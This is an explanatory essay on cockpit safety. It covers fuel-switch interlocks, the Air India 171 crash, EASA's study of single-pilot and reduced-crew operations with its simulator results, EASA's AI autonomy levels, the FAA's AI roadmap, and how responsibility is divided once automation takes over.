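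The Indian Express article argues that an aircraft should either be fully autonomous, with nobody aboard or on the ground able to use it as a weapon, or keep a second human as a check on the first. Full autonomy removes the hostile pilot but leaves nobody to correct the machine. Keeping a second human relies on people such as those who saved the flydubai flight, and is a reason against proposals to fly airliners with a single pilot.

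### The fuel switches

An action may be correct in one emergency and fatal in another. Each engine has a switch that cuts off its fuel. If software could refuse that command, it would need to recognise the situation first:

| Situation | Right action | Effect of software that keeps the fuel on |
|---|---|---|
| Fire in one engine | Cut that engine's fuel | Feeds the fire |
| Both engines healthy, just after take-off | Leave the fuel on | Prevents a crash |
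| Both engines have lost power in flight | Cut the fuel and restore it, to restart them | Prevents the restart |
| Fire on the ground, people about to evacuate | Cut the fuel to both engines | Endangers the evacuation |

Below a set height, software could block a pilot from cutting the fuel to an engine that is producing normal thrust if the other engine has already lost its fuel. This rule might work. It would still let a pilot shut down one burning engine, and it would rarely conflict with good practice, because airlines generally train crews to climb to a safe height before they deal with an engine fire. Blocking the fuel switches whenever there is no fire warning would be too crude, because it would prevent a restart and fire warnings can be wrong.

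Even this rule would put a new device between the pilot and the fuel supply. A fault in the device could keep an engine running when the crew urgently needed to stop it, so engineers would have to show that such faults are rarer than the crashes the rule would prevent.

The crash of Air India Flight 171 shows that the movement of a switch may reveal little about why it moved. The Boeing 787 crashed just after take-off from Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025, killing 260 people. In a preliminary report a month later, India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau said that the fuel switches of both engines had moved to cut-off about one second apart, shortly after the aircraft left the ground, and had later moved back. On the voice recording, one pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other replied that he had not. The report did not identify the speakers or explain why the switches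 had moved.

In October 2026, 16 months after the crash, Enikos.gr still listed its cause as unproven. A detector of hostile pilots would have had a few seconds to distinguish malice from a mistake or a fault, which a rule based only on height and thrust would not need to do.

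## Single-pilot airliners and the rules for AI in the cockpit

The Germanwings co-pilot could crash his aircraft because he was alone in the cockpit. Aircraft manufacturers have nevertheless asked European regulators to consider airliners with one pilot at the controls for hours at a time, and eventually for whole flights. A 2025 study for EASA concluded that nobody can yet show this to be as safe as flying with two pilots.

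### One pilot for part of the flight, or for all of it

European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in jets and in aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. One of them may already take a nap of up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up properly. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, examined a longer version called *extended minimum-crew operations*, in which one pilot flies the cruise alone while the other sleeps. It would work like this:

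1. Before the rest begins, the crew check that the autopilot is working and that they expect no serious faults or bad weather.
2. They agree on the route, the airports they could divert to and what to do in an emergency.
3. One pilot leaves to sleep. In the study, the whole period lasted up to 150 minutes, including time to wake up and be ready for work.
4. The pilot flying wakes the other early if a fault appears or the workload gets too high.
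5. The woken pilot waits for *sleep inertia* to pass. This is the grogginess after waking, which impairs thinking. The two pilots then brief each other and share the work again.

One proposal aims to reduce the number of pilots on long-haul flights. The other would put only one pilot in the cockpit from take-off to landing.

### What the second pilot does

The second pilot does several jobs, and machines have got much further with some than with others:

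| Job | What a machine can do | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-check actions | Check some predictable tasks | A check on unexpected tasks and decisions |
| Share the work | Fly the aircraft and show the steps for a fault | Proof that one pilot can manage the rest |
| Notice incapacity | Ask for a response, or track the eyelids | Reliable detection of a confused or drowsy pilot |
| Challenge a decision | Suggest another airport | A test with real captains in a cockpit |
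| Take over | Land a light aircraft, as Autoland does | An equivalent for airliners |

The best evidence for keeping a second pilot comes from cases of pilot incapacitation. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites US accident data for 1980 to 1989. Pilots on charter and other on-demand flights became incapacitated 32 times, and 32 people died, all on flights with a single pilot. On scheduled airline flights, pilots became incapacitated 51 times, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft every time. The gap would probably be narrower today, because the small aircraft of the 1980s had nothing like Autoland.

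### Nine crews in an A350 simulator

The Dutch and German aerospace centres, NLR and DLR, carried out the study for EASA. They interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots, reviewed earlier research and ran two simulator experiments.

*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) reports the larger experiment, in which nine crews each flew two scenarios in an A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. The captain always left to rest, and the other pilot, usually a senior first officer, flew alone. The captain waited elsewhere in the building without sleeping, and returned to the cockpit two or three minutes after being called back. To represent sleep inertia, the procedure barred him from acting or joining in decisions until 15 minutes after the call.

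In one scenario, a passenger fell ill on a flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires. The cabin crew called the cockpit four times over 35 minutes as the passenger got worse, improved and finally had a heart attack. Four of the nine pilots called the captain back after the first or second call. The other five waited until the fourth, when a doctor on board wanted an immediate landing. The pilots rated the mental demand of working alone as low, with a median of 3 out of 10.

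The other scenario was a double hydraulic failure over the North Atlantic, with the second system failing as the captain sat down. Median mental demand rose to 7.9. Two pilots rated it 10, the maximum, and two others rated it zero. One pilot accidentally disconnected the autopilot seconds after the first failure and noticed only because another alarm sounded.

In eight of the 18 runs, the pilot flying chose a diversion airport before the captain was back on duty, and in four of those eight the crew later changed it. One first officer had turned towards Lisbon without noticing that crosswinds had closed the airport. A machine that only checked his typing would have missed this mistake, which he noticed while explaining the situation to the captain.

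But a second opinion did not always improve the plan. Two of the four changes sent the aircraft to London, which added about an hour of flying, although its warning screen showed an instruction to land as soon as possible. The crews had apparently calculated the landing distance without reverse thrust, which made the nearer runways seem too short, even though reverse thrust still worked. Rutten and colleagues could not establish whether this was caution or an oversight.

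The experiment also showed how deference could delay a call for help. Unlike the crew of United 173, whose captain was awake and sitting beside them, the first officers had to wake theirs. In the debriefings, they said they worried about doing this without good reason. One pilot said operational pressure was the main reason he had not woken the captain straight away.

The captains found it hard to sit and watch. In 11 of the 18 runs they broke the 15-minute rule by doing calculations, entering data or joining in decisions. Several pilots called the rule artificial. Real sleepiness might have made them intervene less, or it might have led them to make poor decisions with the same confidence.

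No crew flew these emergencies with both pilots in their seats from the start, so the experiment shows what can go wrong when a pilot is alone, but not how much more often it goes wrong than with two pilots. Pilots said the A350's automation made the hydraulic failure manageable and that the failure would have been much harder to handle in an older Airbus.

### Woken for an engine fire

The other experiment used real sleep. For *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia”*, Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025) had crews arrive at an A320 simulator in Braunschweig at three in the morning. The captain flew while the first officer slept in the cockpit. The researchers planned to test ten crews twice each but could recruit only five, who flew once each.

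Three crews had the rest period cut short after 67 minutes, when their destination airport closed. An engine caught fire three minutes later. The other two crews finished their rest and faced the same engine fire 40 minutes after the rest period ended.

Both groups dealt with the fire equally fast. But in one of the three interrupted crews, the first officer judged himself unfit to act, and the captain had to do everything alone. Because only three crews were interrupted, the true share of woken pilots who would be unfit could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%. The results therefore don't ease concerns about sleep inertia, which earlier research suggests can last up to 35 minutes.

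The pilots who stayed awake had problems too. Four of the five crews reported high fatigue during the rest period, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep at the controls. They were also more bored during the rest period than before or after it. Both pilots could therefore be unfit at the same time, one from having just woken up and the other from having been alone for two hours.

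### Why EASA did not find equal safety

EASA concluded that an equivalent level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with today's cockpits. It named five concerns: incapacity, fatigue, sleep inertia, cross-checking and physical needs such as going to the toilet.

Some of these are matters of simple timing. In an older simulation of subtle incapacity, the other pilot took 90 seconds on average to notice. If a flight attendant looked in every 15 minutes instead, the average wait would be

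15 ÷ 2 = 7.5 minutes

or five times as long, and the attendant might miss a pilot who was merely confused. Cargo flights often have no cabin crew at all.

A sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet leaves people with 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. The sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on a mask in that time. Healthy pilots also go a little over two hours on average between toilet visits, which is less than the planned 150 minutes.

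Rutten and colleagues found no technology or procedure to replace cross-checking, which made it the hardest problem. Pilots who check their own work may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the mistake.

The study shows that manufacturers have yet to make their case for single-pilot airliners, but it does not show that flying with one pilot is unsafe. Manufacturers had promised new systems to detect incapacity and support the lone pilot, but they gave the researchers no details, so the researchers could not judge whether those systems would work.

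EASA has since focused its rulemaking on new cockpit technology for crews of two. It expects that a "Smart Cockpit" might eventually support other ways of flying if the equipment first proves useful with two pilots. AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) notes that the outcome was no surprise, because EASA had already said in January 2025 that cockpits would have to change.

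### One pilot from take-off to landing

With one pilot for the whole flight, there is no second pilot to wake and take over. If the pilot collapses just after take-off, the aircraft must detect it almost at once, continue the climb, choose an airport and land. Rutten and colleagues' report on this proposal concludes that the aircraft would have to be able to fly almost fully autonomously. The pilot would mainly monitor it and make decisions when something unexpected happened. This is a very clear case of Bainbridge's irony, because the human watches for hours and then has to handle the hardest problem of the flight.

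They considered other ways to replace the second pilot:

- **A trained member of staff on board**, such as a flight attendant, could help in an emergency but would need regular practice. Someone would have to travel on every flight, including cargo flights, which reduces the saving.
- **An operator on the ground who watches several flights** could step in when needed. This depends on a secure radio link, and on a person who may go from boredom to an emergency within seconds.
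- **An operator on the ground for each flight** saves no staff and makes it harder for the two pilots to talk.

Many small jets, such as the Cessna Citation 525 and the Pilatus PC-24, already fly with one pilot. Regulators accept a lower level of safety for small aircraft, partly because they carry far fewer people, so one pilot may be acceptable in these jets but not in an airliner.

A scheme by the NASA researcher Johnson, which Rutten and colleagues use, sorts flights by the condition of the pilot and of the flight. The most difficult combination is an incapacitated pilot in an aircraft that also has a fault or nowhere suitable to land. NASA and the FAA have compared pairs of pilots with lone pilots in a Boeing 737 simulator and found that the lone pilots had a higher workload during failures.

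### EASA's AI levels and who has authority

Approving AI for the cockpit is a separate question from removing a pilot. EASA sorts AI systems by the role they leave to people, and set out the levels in EASA's 2026 paper for a meeting of ICAO. The last column gives what each level implies for authority:

| Level | What the AI does | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision | Stays with people |
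| 1: assistance | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide | The pilot decides and acts |
| 2: human-AI teaming | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | The machine can act, but the pilot can overrule it |
| 3: advanced automation | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | In practice, with the machine |

The assistant that searches manuals for a pilot would be Level 1. An AI that chose a diversion airport and turned the aircraft towards it while the pilot watched would be Level 2. Inside Unmanned Systems' *EASA discusses autonomous operations in new artificial intelligence paper* describes a flight crew that monitors the system and can override or disconnect it at any time. At Level 3, the human may be somewhere else or not involved at all.

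The levels assume that a person supervises the machine, but an automatic rescue system like Auto GCAS monitors the pilot and acts when the pilot fails to. If the pilot can still override it, the system resembles Level 2, although an unconscious pilot cannot oversee it. If the pilot cannot override it, the system has Level 3 authority even though a pilot is at the controls. Besides assigning a level, designers would have to specify who can cancel the takeover and when.

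The levels also apply only to AI, so a cockpit with no AI above Level 1 could still contain dangerous automation. MCAS, for example, was ordinary software, and it overpowered two crews.

### The European rules so far

EASA began with guidance and is now turning it into rules. The second issue of its concept paper, published in March 2024, covered Levels 1 and 2. EASA has already applied its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, requirements written for a particular design that the general rules do not cover.

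In November 2025 EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07. It covers assurance (the evidence that a system will do its job safely), human factors and ethics for Levels 1 and 2. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, the proposal follows the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to each area of aviation.

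In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of the concept paper. The draft adds Level 3, *reinforcement learning*, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards, and symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules. Comments closed on 12 August. As of early October, EASA does not seem to have published a final version of the paper or final rules based on the 2025 proposal.

None of this would allow an airline to remove a pilot. EASA handles crew size in a separate rulemaking task, so an aircraft with an approved AI co-pilot could still need two human pilots.

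### The FAA and systems that keep learning

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) mainly distinguishes between *learned* AI, which stops changing before it enters service, and *learning* AI, which continues to change in use. The FAA favours introducing AI step by step, starting where the risk is low.

The distinction matters because a safety test applies only to the version tested. Suppose engineers record 3,000 successful recoveries. Those results still count next year if the software is the same, but if it has retrained itself on last week's flights, some of the recoveries might now fail, and nobody would know which. Two aircraft of the same type could also start to behave differently, which would make training pilots much harder.

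The two approaches are complementary, since EASA's levels describe how much the machine may do without a person, and the FAA's distinction between learned and learning AI describes how long the evidence about a system remains valid. An AI co-pilot with authority over the controls should stay fixed after training, at least until someone finds a way to test a system that keeps changing.

### The arguments over removing a pilot

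The case for replacing the second pilot with a machine is that, if the machine prevented more crashes, requiring the pilot would lead to more deaths. Second pilots get tired, defer to captains and make mistakes. In Skitka's experiment on automation bias, a second crew member made no measurable difference to how often crews followed wrong advice. A planned sleep might also leave pilots fresher for the landing, although Rutten and colleagues could not say whether it would.

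Manufacturers and airlines also have money at stake. Rutten and colleagues expected most of an airline's costs to change little unless regulators let crews work longer hours in return for the extra rest, and they saw no sign that this would happen. Pilots in the A350 experiment nevertheless feared longer hours. If a flight were legal only because of the planned sleep, waking a colleague could force the crew to divert, which would give the pilot on duty another reason to delay asking for help.

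Pilots' organisations oppose both proposals. In a paper for ICAO's Assembly, IFALPA welcomes automation that supports two pilots but argues that it cannot make up for a missing one without compromising safety. IFALPA also doubts that the new risks could ever be reduced to a tolerable level. That goes further than the EASA study, whose conclusion applies only to what anyone can demonstrate today.

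According to FLYER, the European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents European pilots, took the study to mean that the single-pilot idea had stalled for now. Safety "cannot be compromised for commercial convenience", according to a statement in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. The North American union ALPA has also campaigned against single-pilot airliners. AFM's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025) links EASA's pause to union opposition, but EASA gives only technical reasons.

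The unions have an interest too, because fewer pilots per flight means fewer jobs. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* mentions job security alongside safety. Much of the study's evidence also comes from pilots' ratings and opinions, which is a reason to check their claims against recorded behaviour. However, the wrong turn towards Lisbon and the disconnected autopilot do not depend on opinion.

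Part of the disagreement is about what to compare. Suppose that airliners today have 10 fatal crashes per 100 million flights. Imagine that new equipment would cut this to 4 with two pilots and 8 with one:

| Crew and equipment | Fatal crashes per 100 million flights |
|---|---|
| Two pilots, today's cockpit | 10 |
| One pilot, new cockpit | 8 |
| Two pilots, new cockpit | 4 |

A manufacturer could truthfully claim that one pilot in the new cockpit is safer than two are today, even if a union is also right that removing the second pilot from the new cockpit doubles the number of crashes. EASA's test of equivalence favours the manufacturer's case because it compares the proposal with today's two-pilot flights. But EASA also plans to introduce the equipment with two pilots first, which would reveal the lower crash rate, and passengers might then be reluctant to accept a higher one.

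### What could show that one pilot is as safe as two?

Counting crashes would be far too slow a way to test whether single-pilot cruise is safe. Showing that the fatal crash rate is below 1 in 10 million flights would take about 30 million flights without a fatal crash, by the same calculation as for a hostile-pilot detector's false alarms. If 500,000 flights a year used single-pilot cruise, that would take 60 years.

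Simulators are quicker, but nine crews are far too few. If crews of two made a serious mistake in 5% of emergencies and lone pilots made one in 10%, an experiment would need about 430 crews in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would be expensive, but airlines already train their pilots in simulators regularly and could build the experiment's scenarios into that training.

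The risk can also be broken into parts that are easier to measure. For incapacity,

risk per hour = r · q

where r is how often a dangerous incapacity occurs and q is the chance that the rescue fails. Rutten and colleagues put sudden, complete incapacity in older pilots at around one in a million, which is presumably per flying hour. Meeting the usual limit for a catastrophic failure, one in a billion hours, would then require

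q = 10⁻⁹ ÷ 10⁻⁶ = 1 in 1,000

About 3,000 successful rescues in a row would support that figure, and engineers could attempt this with realistic simulations.

Partial incapacity is much harder to deal with. In the study's survey, pilots reported noticing it in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. The survey did not define the term, and the figure includes severe tiredness, so most cases were probably harmless. The number of tests needed depends heavily on how many would be dangerous if the pilot were alone:

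| Share of cases that would be dangerous | Dangerous cases per hour | Rescues that may fail | Successful tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in a million | 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 200 in a million | 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 |

Nobody knows which row is closer to the truth. Ordinary two-pilot flights could help to find out if a monitoring system ran silently, like the hostile-pilot detector, while the pilots reported any impairment they noticed in each other. At the rate in the survey, a million flight hours would produce about 2,000 cases for comparing the system with a human colleague. The comparison would leave out any case that neither the colleague nor the system detected. It also would not show how a pilot behaves after two hours with nobody to talk to, so claiming equivalence would still require a gradual trial of single-pilot cruise.

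### Who is responsible after a machine takes over?

The captain is normally responsible for the whole flight. In the A350 experiment, captains said that they would always want to take part in any decision to divert for this reason. Single-pilot cruise would make a captain responsible for choices that a colleague made while the captain was asleep, and an AI co-pilot would add choices that no person made.

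A fair way to divide responsibility is by who had the information, the controls and the time to change the outcome. If an assistant recommends the wrong airport and the pilot has ten minutes to check it, the pilot shares responsibility with the people who designed and approved the assistant. If a machine pushes the nose down near the ground and the pilot has a few seconds to work out why, he is not really overseeing it, and responsibility should lie mainly with the manufacturer, the regulator that approved the design and the airline that trained him. The pilots of Lion Air 610 could not reasonably be held responsible for a system that their manuals did not mention.

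Courts may already look beyond the pilots' last actions, as the French appeals court did in the Flight 447 case. In its roadmap, the FAA warns against treating AI as a person. Software cannot pay compensation or lose a licence, so its duties have to belong to a company or a named individual.

Returning control to the pilot needs its own rule. A pilot who has been unconscious may have his hands on the controls before he understands where the aircraft is. The machine could keep flying until he confirms that he is ready, and record the time of the handover, the information it gave him and what he did next. Without that record, investigators could not tell whether the pilot made a mistake or the machine returned control before he was fit to fly.
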